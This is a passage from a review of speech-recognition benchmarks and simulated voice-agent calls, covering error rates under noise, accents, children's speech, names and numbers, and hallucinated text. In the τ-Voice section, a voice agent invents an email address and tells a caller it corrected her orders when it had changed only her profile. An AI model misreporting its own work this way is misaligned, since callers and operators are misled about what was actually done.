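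Average error rates can hide such failures. If nine of ten equally long clips are transcribed perfectly and half the words in the other are wrong, the average is only 5%. Tay and colleagues therefore also track the 90th percentile, the error rate that only the worst tenth of clips exceed. When they gradually increased the echo on read speech, Qwen2-Audio's average error rate rose slowly and its 90th percentile rose faster. They then use a standard curve-fitting method to find the "P90 elbow", the amount of echo at which the 90th percentile starts to rise more steeply. A company could have its agent ask callers to repeat their request when the echo exceeds this amount, instead of trusting the transcript. The elbow would have to be found again for each system and each distortion, because the effects can vary widely, as Qwen2-Audio's collapse under G.711 shows.

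Newer versions have since replaced most of the seven systems, including Nova 2, Scribe v1 and Qwen2-Audio. Outsiders can test the newer versions on the distorted read English and the accents, but licensing restrictions have so far kept Boson AI from releasing the conversations, children's speech and short utterances, where the error rates were highest.

### Rooms and distant microphones

WildASR simulates rooms with the image-source method, a simple technique that treats each wall as a mirror and calculates echoes as if they came from copies of the speaker on the other side. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) point out in *FFASR* that such methods leave out sound bending around obstacles, scattering off surfaces and resonating at low frequencies. Their benchmark tests newer recognisers in a more detailed simulation of 14 furnished rooms.

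Fifteen people read sentences in a chamber that absorbs all echoes. The researchers discarded about a quarter of the recordings for mispronunciations, hesitations and faults, which left 889 clips. They simulated how each clip would sound if recorded in a room by a microphone about four metres away on average, with one or two sources of noise. The same people and sentences appear in every condition. The table shows the WER of the 15 leading systems, all openly available models.

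| Condition | Mean | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recording, no room | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Room, quiet background | 10.1 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| Room, moderate background | 20.5 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
| Room, loud background | 41.3 | 28.4 | 57.0 |

The systems' error rates were within 1.6 points of one another on the original recordings but almost 29 points apart in the loudest rooms. A test on clean recordings would therefore hardly help a buyer choose a recogniser for a noisy room. In the loudest rooms, the background noise ranged from slightly louder than the voice to 6 decibels quieter. When the speaker walked around, the average error rate rose by a further 1.3 to 2.7 points.

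These errors are much larger than those in WildASR's distance test, where six of the seven systems had an average error of 6.6% with the microphone up to 16 metres away. The difference is probably due to noise, which the distance test doesn't add. Testing one factor at a time identifies causes, but a real room combines several factors, and their combined effect can be much larger than their separate effects suggest.

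FFASR comes mostly from researchers at Treble Technologies, which sells the simulation software. To check the simulation's realism, they measured how sound travels between many positions in one office, with bare walls, with furniture and with sound-absorbing panels. They then compared recognisers on the measured and simulated versions. The average WER was 29.0% with the measurements and 27.7% with the simulation. For individual systems the two typically differed by about 1.7 points, although the gap reached 12.7 points for a less robust one. This is good evidence that the simulation works for that office, but the researchers had no measurements from other buildings.

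Meetings recorded on close and distant microphones at once allow a similar comparison without simulation. In *Beyond the Lab*, Pind (2026) reports that George Saon of IBM made this comparison with speech from the AMI meetings. WERs were about 2.5 to 4 times as high on the distant microphones, depending on the model. Pind is the head of Treble, but Treble produced neither the recordings nor the comparison.

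### Whether robust systems also lead on clean speech

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) shows how the rankings of recognisers change under 114 alterations, including noise, echo, changes of speed and pitch, and sounds designed to make a particular model fail. It measures robustness as the rise in WER from clean to altered speech. When averaging over alterations, it divides each rise by an estimate of how much the sound quality suffered, so errors on slightly damaged audio count for more.

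NVIDIA's Canary, which was first on the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time, ranked fifth for robustness to alterations other than deliberate attacks. Whisper Large v2 was the most robust to these, although it was tenth on the leaderboard. Canary had the lower error rate on clean English, 6.0% against 8.0%, but was much more sensitive to echo and to changes of speed and pitch. In Spanish, Canary had the lowest error rate on clean audiobooks, 3.2%, but its error rate rose by 205 percentage points with accented speakers.

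Across all the models, however, those with lower error rates on clean speech also tended to be more robust. This is expected under restriction of range, which makes rankings unreliable mainly among the leading systems.

Shah and colleagues also used near and distant microphones at meetings and dinner parties. On their adjusted scale, the rise from audiobooks for Whisper Large v2 was 34.9 with near microphones and 40.9 with distant ones, so most of the difficulty was present even with near microphones. But the adjustment probably understates the effect of distance, because it gives less weight to errors on badly degraded recordings.

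### Short and unfinished utterances

People often answer a voice agent with a single word such as "yes" or "stop". To test recognition of short utterances, Tay and colleagues took clips of fewer than six words from a collection of YouTube speech. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate, averaged over four languages, was 3.8% on undistorted read sentences and 52.7% on these clips. In English alone, its error rates were 2.8% and 73.9%, the latter the highest of the seven systems tested. GPT-4o Transcribe had the lowest error rate on the English clips, at 38.7%.

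Long wrong outputs on short clips can inflate these numbers, so they don't mean that the systems got half or three quarters of the utterances wrong. In one case a speaker said "Yeah" and the model output a 16-word apology for being unable to listen to audio, a WER of 1,600% on that clip. The English set lasts about six minutes and has 318 clips of at most five words each, so a single apology of that length adds at least one percentage point to the overall WER.

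The hallucination error rate is the share of transcripts judged to contain made-up content or to change the speaker's meaning, so it is less sensitive than WER to the length of a wrong answer. By this measure, failures on the short English clips were still frequent, but the systems ranked differently. The rate was 27.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 36.3% for Nova 2, although Nova 2 had a much lower WER, at 43.2%.

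The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Changing "no I can" to "no I can't" gets only one word wrong but reverses the answer. On speech that mixed Chinese and English, Nova 2 got 33.7% of words and characters wrong, but 68.4% of its transcripts counted as hallucinations. The harm from these errors depends on what the agent does with the transcript. Identifying hallucinations requires judging meaning, which is less certain than counting wrong words.

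Live agents sometimes cut callers off, so the researchers also trimmed recordings in the middle of a sentence or word and trimmed the reference transcripts to match. Six systems had English WERs between 10.6% and 15.3% on these clips, and GPT-4o Transcribe had 38.1%. In one published failure, the clip ended at "so Putin took the" and the model completed the sentence. Added words are more dangerous in a command, where an agent might act on "delete all" when the caller said only "delete".

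People can understand most of the speech in WildASR. Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7% on a sample of the clips. This is one figure for the whole benchmark, and the researchers had already removed unintelligible recordings, so it doesn't show how well people would do on one-second utterances or on conversation with noise gaps.

### Accents, age and language

The table gives word error rates for English and character error rates for Chinese for different groups of speakers. It also includes the error rate on the undistorted Chinese sentences from FLEURS.

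| System | English, older | English, accents | English, children | Chinese, FLEURS | Chinese, accents | Chinese, older | Chinese, children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.7 | 3.0 | 18.2 | 6.1 | 62.5 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.7 | 7.5 | 51.0 | 34.0 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8 | 5.0 | 25.1 | 6.7 | 49.9 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5 | 6.8 | 26.7 | 9.1 | 7.5 | 18.6 | 23.4 |
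| Nova 2 | 2.9 | 6.6 | 27.4 | 10.1 | 59.2 | 51.6 | 54.4 |
| Scribe v1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 29.3 | 8.7 | 37.9 | 42.3 | 65.1 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 1.1 | 2.6 | 29.4 | 6.4 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 39.9 |

All seven systems had error rates below 7% on accented English and below 3% on older English speakers. These are good results, but the recordings were fairly easy. Both sets come from GLOBE, a collection made for training speech synthesisers, which need clear recordings. Every system did better on the older speakers than on the undistorted English sentences from FLEURS. "Older" means 50 and above, an age at which many people's voices have changed little. About a quarter of the accented clips are Canadian or Australian, and these don't test second-language speech, on which Hume found higher error rates.

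The results for Chinese are very different. Qwen2-Audio came second to last on the Chinese FLEURS sentences but first on regional accents, older speakers and children, by a wide margin each time. On regional accents its error rate was 7.5%, compared with 37.9% for the next best system. A company that chose a recogniser for callers across China by its FLEURS score would have rejected the best of the seven. Tay and colleagues suggest that Qwen2-Audio had learned from a broader range of Chinese speech. It may also have trained on recordings from the same public collections as the test, which would make the test partly in-distribution for this model alone.

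Differences between the recordings could explain why age appears to matter more in Chinese than in English. The older Chinese speakers come from a collection of conversations among very elderly people, and the Chinese children were three to five years old. Clips of the older Chinese speakers also average two seconds, compared with six for older English speakers.

General-purpose models such as Gemini need a written instruction to transcribe, and its wording affected some of these results. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten instructions with the same meaning. In English, its error rates had a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points across the ten. In Chinese, the standard deviation was 8.3 points for older speakers, 13.7 for accents and 46.1 for children, so the model's ranking on Chinese children's speech depends largely on which instruction the tester chooses. Anyone comparing such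 models for a voice agent would need to test several wordings.

### Children's speech

Every system tested in WildASR had an error rate of at least 18.2% on speech from English-speaking children. Children have higher voices than adults, hesitate more and pronounce many words differently. The English set has only 300 clips, about 20 minutes of speech, but other studies also found high error rates. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* gives error rates of 40 to 76% for two openly available models on children under six, as of June 2025. Leading systems at that time had error rates of 6 to 7% on public tests of adult speech.

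Newer models vary widely in accuracy. *KIRA* (2026), which describes a reading test for children, compares seven models on MyST, a public collection of children's speech. Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 38.12%, and two versions of NVIDIA's Parakeet had 14.91% and 13.88%. After further training, the two Parakeet models reached 8.95% and 8.84%.

Such large gains suggest that the original models had too little training on children's voices and that most of the speech is recognisable. The amount of extra training can be small. In *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026), the most accurate model for Dutch children was a medium-sized Whisper with about eight hours of additional training on their speech.

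With funding from the Gates Foundation, DrivenData collected much more English data and ran a public competition using it. The resulting open model, pasketti-word, started from Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and was trained on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children. It makes roughly half as many errors as the leading open alternatives. On recordings not used in training, its WER was 5% for children of 12 and over, 10% for ages 8 to 11, 11% for ages 5 to 7 and 31% for ages 3 and 4. A voice agent could now be fairly accurate for school pupils but would still get almost a third of preschoolers' words wrong.

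### Synthetic test speech

Recordings of children are scarce, and a speech synthesiser could produce a test set much more cheaply. Tay and colleagues tested this by having a synthesiser read the transcripts of their English child clips. Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 3.7% on the synthetic clips and 21.7% on the real recordings. The words were identical, so the difference must come from the voices and how they spoke. The synthesiser imitated the pitch of a child's voice but left out hesitations and unsteady pronunciation. A developer who relied on the synthetic clips would have expected about a sixth of the errors that real children's speech caused.

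Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, measured how much a synthetic test set is worth in real recordings. They had three synthesisers read the sentences of 507 Turkish recordings. Let W be a recogniser's WER on all the real recordings, W(S) its WER on the synthetic set and Ŵ(n) its WER on n real recordings drawn at random. The set is worth n recordings if, averaged over the recognisers,

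expected |Ŵ(n) − W| = |W(S) − W|

A synthetic set worth nine recordings therefore estimates the true error rate about as well as nine real clips would.

One synthesiser's built-in voices were worth just nine recordings because their speech was 5.7 points easier than the real speech. The best set came from a different synthesiser. The researchers cloned each speaker's voice and added the original recording's background noise and tone, which made the set worth 122 recordings. The figure was 70 with 19 recognisers instead of six. Both estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for 122 runs from 49 to 239.

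Synthetic speech can also be harder to recognise than real speech. On a second Turkish collection, one synthesiser's built-in voice had a WER 4.5 points higher than the real recordings. Adding the sound of the original recording helped when the synthetic speech was too easy, but made things worse when it was already too hard. A developer needs some real recordings for comparison to tell which case applies.

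Voice clones did help to identify which sentences were difficult. For the synthesiser behind the best set, cloning raised the correlation between errors on real and synthetic versions of the same sentence from 0.41 to 0.55. The third synthesiser's clones had the highest correlation, 0.62, but their WER was 10.2 points too low, which made the set worth only three recordings. Tuncer and colleagues recommend cloning the voices in a small set of real recordings and using the same recordings to check the synthetic error rate.

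## Wrong names, wrong numbers and invented words

WER gives every word the same weight. Suppose a customer says "do not send the parcel to my old address". One recogniser leaves out "the" and another leaves out "not". Both transcripts have one deletion in nine words, a WER of 11.1%, but only the second would lead an agent to send the parcel to the wrong place.

WER can also miss an error completely. If a recogniser writes "anna_lee" as "anna lee" in an email address, text normalisation may remove the difference before scoring. According to *Preference-ASR*, standard normalisation rules erase formatting distinctions that users care about.

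### Names, numbers and codes

Since December 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard has also reported entity match, the share of names, numbers, addresses and other critical values that a reader could recover exactly from the transcript. The score comes from Voice Code Bench, 300 recordings of English workplace speech that contain 1,482 such values. The company Besimple AI built the set by choosing the values first and then writing each script around them.

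Zhong and Bezzam report that Whisper Large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both have a WER near 10% on these recordings, but their entity match scores are 87.31% and 78.81%. Whisper therefore lost about 188 values and Parakeet about 314.

The difference grows when a task needs several values. If each value is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of getting five values right is p⁵. That is 51% for Whisper (0.8731⁵) and 30% for Parakeet (0.7881⁵).

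But errors may not be independent. They may cluster in a few tasks, like errors on one speaker's clips, and leave more of the other tasks intact. If Whisper's errors were concentrated in as few tasks as possible, 87% of tasks would succeed, but only 37% would if no task had more than one error. Entity match alone doesn't determine where the success rate falls in that range.

Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026), which compares 17 systems on the same recordings, can be used to check this. It reports each system's task success rate, the share of recordings in which the system got every value right. The recordings contain 4.94 values on average, so the table's "expected" column is entity match raised to the power 4.94. All figures are percentages.

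| System | WER | Entity match | Task success, expected | Task success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live Transcribe | 5.9 | 91.4 | 64 | 67.7 |
| Cartesia Ink 2 | 9.2 | 89.5 | 58 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 4.0 | 88.7 | 55 | 59.7 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 5.8 | 87.2 | 51 | 54.3 |
| Cohere Transcribe | 7.0 | 83.9 | 42 | 44.7 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 5.5 | 77.1 | 28 | 30.3 |

The measured rates are only about three to four points above the expected ones, partly because the number of values varies between recordings, and those with few values are easier to get completely right. Independence is therefore a good approximation on this test. It may be a worse one for telephone calls, where a bad line can affect everything a caller says.

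WER says almost nothing about task success here. Whisper and AssemblyAI's system have nearly the same WER, but Whisper completes 24 percentage points more tasks. Across all 17 systems, the correlation between word accuracy and task success works out to 0.05. Restriction of range contributes to this, since every system has a WER between 4.0 and 10.4%, and a much worse recogniser would surely lose more values. (These WERs are lower than the leaderboard's because Vals AI accepts either the spoken or the written form of each value.)

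On average, the systems recovered 98 to 99% of dates, plain numbers, percentages, measurements and phone extensions, but only 62% of email addresses, 57% of postal addresses, 52% of file paths, 51% of commands and 46% of web addresses. A booking line that needs five values of the easy kinds should get all five right in 90 to 95% of calls. A shop that needs a new postal address would fail on the address alone in about four calls out of ten.

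In one published sample, GPT-4o transcribed about 100 words on a returned parcel with hardly any mistakes, but got only one of the four values right. It wrote "lakeroot" for "lakeroute" in a web address, "RMA-WROMG" for "RMA-WRONG", and "SN-KHR-2001" for the serial number "SN-K8R-2001".

A language model decides whether each value is recoverable, so a phone number counts with or without spaces. The leaderboard uses a fixed version of Qwen3.8-27B as judge and publishes the scoring code. Vals AI compared a model judge with a human reviewer on 200 decisions and found no disagreement, but it doesn't name the model, which may not be the leaderboard's judge. With a sample of that size, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 22 of the 1,482 values. That is far less than the 126-value gap between Whisper and Parakeet, but enough to change the order of systems one percentage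 point apart.

The judge may also be more lenient than the software behind an agent. It has the expected value to compare with the transcript, so it can recognise a spelled-out email address that an agent, with only the transcript, might assemble wrongly. However, Vals AI gave the recognisers no list of likely names or codes, and a company that supplies one may get better results.

### How recognisers invent words

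A hallucination is fluent text in a transcript that nobody said. Most recent recognisers write their transcripts one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model calculates

p(next token | audio, text so far)

for every token it knows. With clear speech, the audio makes one token far more likely than the rest. If the audio is silent, noisy or cut off, it hardly favours any token, and the choice depends mostly on which words usually follow the text so far. When an agent cuts a caller off after "I'd like to cancel my", the recogniser may add "order", although the caller was about to say "appointment". Tay and colleagues found completions of this kind in clips that they had trimmed in mid-sentence.

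A recogniser can also output a marker that ends the transcript, but it has to learn when to do so. Whisper was trained on internet audio, and earlier work links its tendency to write "Thank you for watching" over silence to YouTube videos. A model can also get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes another more likely.

Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, measured how much recognisers depend on the sound of each word. They took nearly 9,000 clips of talks, meetings and audiobooks and silenced one word or short phrase in each. For six models they then calculated

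contribution = log [p(word | earlier words, full audio) / p(word | earlier words, audio with the word silenced)]

and averaged over the tokens of longer words. They counted a contribution as low if the sound of the word no more than doubled its probability. Depending on the model, 33 to 49% of correctly recognised single words had a low contribution. When the models transcribed the silenced clips, they still wrote 76 to 83% of the targets in the lowest fifth by contribution, but only about 1% of those in the highest fifth.

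Even for a low-contribution word, a model still had the sound of the rest of the sentence, so it didn't necessarily guess from the text alone. But recognisers evidently fill in many words that they can't hear. This helps when a cough covers a predictable word, but does harm when they add a word that nobody said. WER doesn't indicate how much a model does this. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, Sailor and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.03 between WER and the share of low-contribution words. Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest average WER, 5.2%, but the second-highest share of low-contribution words, 43.7%.

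A speech recognizer with a stronger language model does not necessarily invent more words. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* tested several systems on about 26,000 recordings of prompted American speech with 30% of the audio blanked out. Whisper Small inserted 51,797 extra words, 86% of them in repetition loops. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which contains a full large language model, inserted only 1,353, and 3% of these were repetitions. Two versions of Granite Speech, which also contain large language models, inserted 7,689 and 10,187 words, about half of them repetitions. The paper attributes the difference between Granite and Qwen to Granite's heavier compression of the audio before it reaches the language model, although the systems also differ in their training data.

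Recognisers can invent words even when nobody has damaged the audio. In the same study, Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 1.92% on clean LibriSpeech. On 511 clips of Indian-accented English, it inserted 495 words, which made up half of its errors. It turned "grow sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". Large v3 had an insertion rate of 9.62% on these clips, compared with 1.53% for the smaller Whisper Medium.

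### How often hallucinations occur

The first large outside study, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), tested Whisper on 13,140 segments of recorded interviews, each about a sentence long, from 437 people. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group. The researchers ran the segments through OpenAI's service in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed and were longer than the true one, then checked these by hand.

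They found hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses anything that Whisper invented identically both times. Of the hallucinated transcripts, 38% contained at least one of three kinds of harm:

- violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, in 19%
- made-up names, relationships or illnesses, in 13%
- false authority, such as thanks to viewers or links to websites, in 8%

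One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

Hallucinations occurred in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that pauses are one cause. On average, 41% of an aphasia recording contained no speech, compared with 15% of a control recording, and a larger share of silence predicted hallucination after they adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics. But the difference within the aphasia group was small. Silence made up 42.4% of segments with hallucinations and 40.6% of the others.

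By December 2023, after an update, only 12 of the 187 segments still produced hallucinations. The researchers found none when five rival companies' services transcribed the same segments, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison was unfair to Whisper, because they had chosen the segments on which Whisper had failed, and the rivals could have invented text on other audio.

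In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) compared about 20 models on a range of datasets, using up to 1,000 clips from each. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare each reference transcript with the recogniser's output and label the output "hallucination error", "non-hallucination" or "no error". The hallucination error rate, which Tay and colleagues also used, is the share of all transcripts labelled "hallucination error".

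Whisper Large v3 had a hallucination error rate of 0.3% on LibriSpeech and 10.1% on AMI meetings. Two datasets with almost the same WER could have very different hallucination error rates. Whisper's WER was 19.2% on recorded medical consultations and 18.8% on speech from the US Supreme Court, but its hallucination error rate was 4.5% on the consultations and 15.4% on the court speech.

Atwany and colleagues also measured each dataset's distance from LibriSpeech by comparing the average internal representations that a neural network forms of the two. The increase in hallucination error rate correlated with this distance at 0.91. This fits the mechanism, since unfamiliar audio should give a model less evidence of what was said. But the correlation doesn't isolate a cause, because the datasets farther from LibriSpeech also differ from it in noise, vocabulary and the quality of their reference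 transcripts.

The judge is also a weakness because it has no access to the audio. It can't distinguish an invented phrase from a badly misheard one, and it may count a mistake in the reference as the recogniser's. On a sample of very poor transcripts, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time.

*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) measures hallucination using human labels. The researchers ran seven recognisers on all 57,390 segments of the Earnings22 calls and selected the ones where the transcripts differed most. Two annotators listened to each selected segment and marked any text that had no counterpart in the audio, and a third settled disagreements. In the final 3,611 segments, hallucination rates ranged from 21.4% for a modified version of OpenAI's Whisper to 43.8% for Whisper Large v2. NVIDIA's Canary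 and Parakeet models hallucinated in 30 to 34% of segments, so the problem is not specific to OpenAI's models.

These rates apply only to clips chosen for their difficulty, but they imply a minimum for the whole collection. Whisper Large v3 invented or looped text in 858 of the selected segments, so its rate over all the calls would be 1.5% even if it made no such error anywhere else. For Parakeet the minimum is 2.1%. Much of the invented text was short and common, such as "you", "okay" and "thank you", but GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of each model's hallucinations as severe distortions of meaning. Some occurred in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%.

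Automatic counts of hallucinations may be too high. Barański and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to detect hallucinations in Whisper Large v3's output by comparing it with corrected references. Judged against the human labels, it found 63% of the hallucinations, but only 30% of the transcripts it flagged contained one, so it flagged about twice as many transcripts as the humans did. Atwany and colleagues used the same model, though with different instructions and clips, and their rates could be too high by a similar factor. That would not easily explain the gap between 0.3% on audiobooks and 10.1% on meetings.

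Recordings without speech need no judge, because any text in the transcript is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier result in which Whisper Large v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, the newer systems Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR produced text for 25.2%, 25.2% and 29.3% of noise-only files. A model that the researchers trained to recognise uncertain signals produced text for 4.5%. An agent's voice activity detector should block much of this audio before it reaches the recogniser, so the rates in calls depend on how much noise the detector lets through.

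Telephone speech also raises the hallucination rate. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports consistently low rates for Qwen2-Audio and a small Voxtral model on VoxPopuli, but rates of up to 20% on CALLHOME, a collection of telephone conversations. Recognisers built on language models can also fail in other ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes models that translate speech without being asked to, drop long stretches of it, or carry out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it.

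### What context can repair

A good language model can repair many recognition errors, either inside the recogniser or afterwards, using the same knowledge of language that produces hallucinations. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser that uses its own recent transcript when transcribing the next stretch of audio. Once a person's name or a technical abbreviation has come up, the model can write it consistently. In the report's examples, the model transcribes the same audio as a similar-sounding but wrong phrase when it doesn't have the earlier text.

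The limits of repair follow from Bayes' rule. For any candidate for what the speaker said,

p(candidate | transcript, context) ∝ p(transcript | candidate) × p(candidate | context)

The first factor is high for every candidate that sounds like the transcript, so the choice between them depends on the second. That factor easily corrects "cancer my order" to "cancel my order", but if the transcript has "fifty chairs" and the customer said "fifteen", both candidates sound right and make sense. "Do send the parcel to my old address" also looks correct, even if the customer said "don't send".

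Names fall in between, because a list of likely names can supply the missing context. *OSynth* (2026) tests how well systems understand meetings. Names, numbers and technical terms accounted for about two thirds of the recognition errors that the researchers extracted from one system's output. A list of workplace jargon let the system recover the abbreviations "BLE" and "ARCBUS". Accuracy on numbers improved less, because the workplace files contained few numbers to check against.

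Without such a list, language models can't reliably restore a name that is missing from all of the recogniser's candidate transcripts, as *DeRAGEC* (2025) notes. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026), a study of spoken search questions, attributes most failures to corrupted names and tests a simple remedy that replaces each name with the closest-sounding entry in an index. This can't help if the right name is not in the index or if two entries sound the same. *RECOVER* (2026) combines several transcripts of the same audio with a search for candidate names and terms. It reduced errors in names and terms by up to 49%, so about half remained even in the best case.

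Correction can also add errors. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) reports that when the language model DeepSeek v2 corrected transcripts of read Mandarin, the character error rate rose from 5.06% to 53.10%, mostly because the model inserted text. Adding steps to detect errors first and verify each correction reduced the rate to 4.69%, slightly better than with no correction.

Checking a number against a company's records can help catch errors that the surrounding words can't reveal. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers with randomly assigned eight-digit account numbers. There are 100 million possible numbers, so a number with one wrong digit belongs to another customer only about once in 10,000 errors. Otherwise the agent finds no account and can ask the caller to repeat the number. But the company has no record to check a quantity, a new delivery address or a new customer's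 email address against.

Invented text is hard to catch from the transcript alone, because it often reads as naturally as real speech. Barański and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify transcripts with hallucinations by estimating how unlikely the text was. It scored at most 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their best detector missed about 40% of the hallucinations, and nearly half of its alarms were false. It also used the recogniser's internal signals, which an agent that receives only plain text doesn't have.

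## Voice agents tested in simulated calls

Transcript scores don't measure whether a voice agent does what the caller wanted. An agent can mishear a name and recover by asking the caller to spell it, or get every word right and still cancel the wrong order. Researchers therefore also test complete agents in simulated calls. One AI system plays a customer with a goal, and the agent can look up and change records in an invented company's database. At the end, a program checks whether the records are correct.

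### How a simulated call works

In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) turned 278 written customer service tasks into telephone calls: 114 for a shop, 114 for a phone company and 50 for an airline. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, which sells customer service agents. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and xAI released between December 2025 and February 2026. All three are speech-to-speech models, which take in audio and reply in audio without first producing a transcript.

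In one task, the agent must exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct the caller's address on two orders and her profile. The caller, Mei Patel, can't remember her email address, so the agent has to find her account by name and postcode. In the published call, Google's agent made up an email address and searched for it before she had given any details. It later found her account from her spelled-out name, but it corrected the address only on her profile, told her that it had corrected the orders too, and never exchanged the puzzle. The agent had understood her name and postcode, so better recognition alone would probably not have been enough for it to complete the task.

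OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines from a short list of facts, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. The simulation advances in steps of 200 milliseconds, and both sides send that much audio in each step, so they can talk over each other. Simulated time stops while GPT-4.1 decides what to say, which lets the researchers use a capable model without adding unnatural pauses.

Each agent attempted every task under two conditions. The "clean" calls have American voices, no background noise and a caller who never interrupts. The "realistic" calls differ in three ways:

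- Accents: the voices are an elderly American and speakers with Bengali, Sichuanese, Senegalese French and Maharashtrian accents.
- Noise: a street, a television or people talking can be heard at about 15 decibels below the caller's voice. A siren, dog bark or similar sound occurs about once a minute, a fifth of the caller's utterances are muffled, and short pieces of audio go missing.
- Turn-taking: the caller interrupts, murmurs "mm-hmm", coughs and says things like "hold on" to someone else.

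Both conditions include telephone compression, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of compression. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on one attempt, and the results of two language models that did the same tasks in writing.

| Tasks | GPT-5 with reasoning, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI, clean | OpenAI, realistic | xAI, clean | xAI, realistic | Google, clean | Google, realistic |
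|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85 | 54 | 49 | 35 | 51 | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Shop | 81 | 76 | 71 | 45 | 48 | 39 | 45 | 30 |
| Airline | 83 | 53 | 48 | 40 | 46 | 36 | 28 | 30 |
| Phone company | 90 | 34 | 28 | 21 | 58 | 40 | 20 | 18 |

### How much of the loss comes from recognition

Even on clean calls, the voice agents' success rates were 34 to 54 percentage points below GPT-5's in text. Accents, noise and interruptions on the realistic calls lowered them by only another 5 to 14 points. But the first gap can't be attributed to speech alone, because GPT-5 is a different model from any of the voice agents and can reason at length before it replies. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason in this way, solved 54% of the tasks in text, only three points more than xAI's agent solved on clean calls. On the phone company's tasks, xAI's agent did much better by voice than GPT-4.1 did in text. The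 gap between text and voice therefore depends heavily on the choice of text model. The comparison of clean and realistic calls is more reliable, because the models are the same in both.

*τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested newer voice models with different amounts of reasoning on 150 tasks in each of six languages. More reasoning raised the share of tasks solved from 41% to 56% for OpenAI's model and from 36% to 54% for Google's. The callers and tasks were the same, so many failures at the lower setting can't have been due to unintelligible audio. Some of the gain could still involve recognition, since a model that reasons longer may make better use of a spelled-out name.

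The extra reasoning raised the share of calls in which the agent replied late, missed a turn or kept talking when interrupted, from 8% to 28% for OpenAI's model and from 48% to 77% for Google's. A text agent can think for as long as it needs, but a caller who hears nothing for several seconds may assume the line is dead.

Two people also examined 91 failed τ-voice calls, both clean and realistic, and labelled the first critical error in each. The clean calls came from 20 tasks that two text models had solved but most of the voice agents had not. The realistic calls came from 19 tasks that most of the voice agents had solved on clean calls but not on realistic ones.

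| First critical error | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned or acted wrongly | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard the caller | 10 | 16 |
| Agent made up information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent missed speech or went silent | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

Mishearing was the first error in 23% of failed calls under clean conditions and 33% under realistic ones. The paper attributes 79 to 90% of failures to agent behaviour, but that figure separates the agent's errors from the simulated caller's and doesn't distinguish recognition errors from reasoning errors. If mishearing caused a third of the 5 to 14 point drop from clean to realistic calls, it would account for about two to five points.

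With only 48 calls, that estimate is rough, and the true share could easily be a fifth or nearly a half. The clean group included only tasks that text models could solve, which excludes many that are hard to reason about, so mishearing probably accounts for a smaller share of all clean failures. But the labels could understate mishearing, because the raters counted a wrong value in a database query as a reasoning error, and a misheard word may sometimes have caused the wrong value.

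In both groups, the most common obstacle was identifying the caller. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter. These recognition errors were especially damaging because an agent that can't find the account can't do anything else the caller asks. Even with the right name, the agent could still go wrong later, as it did with Mei Patel.

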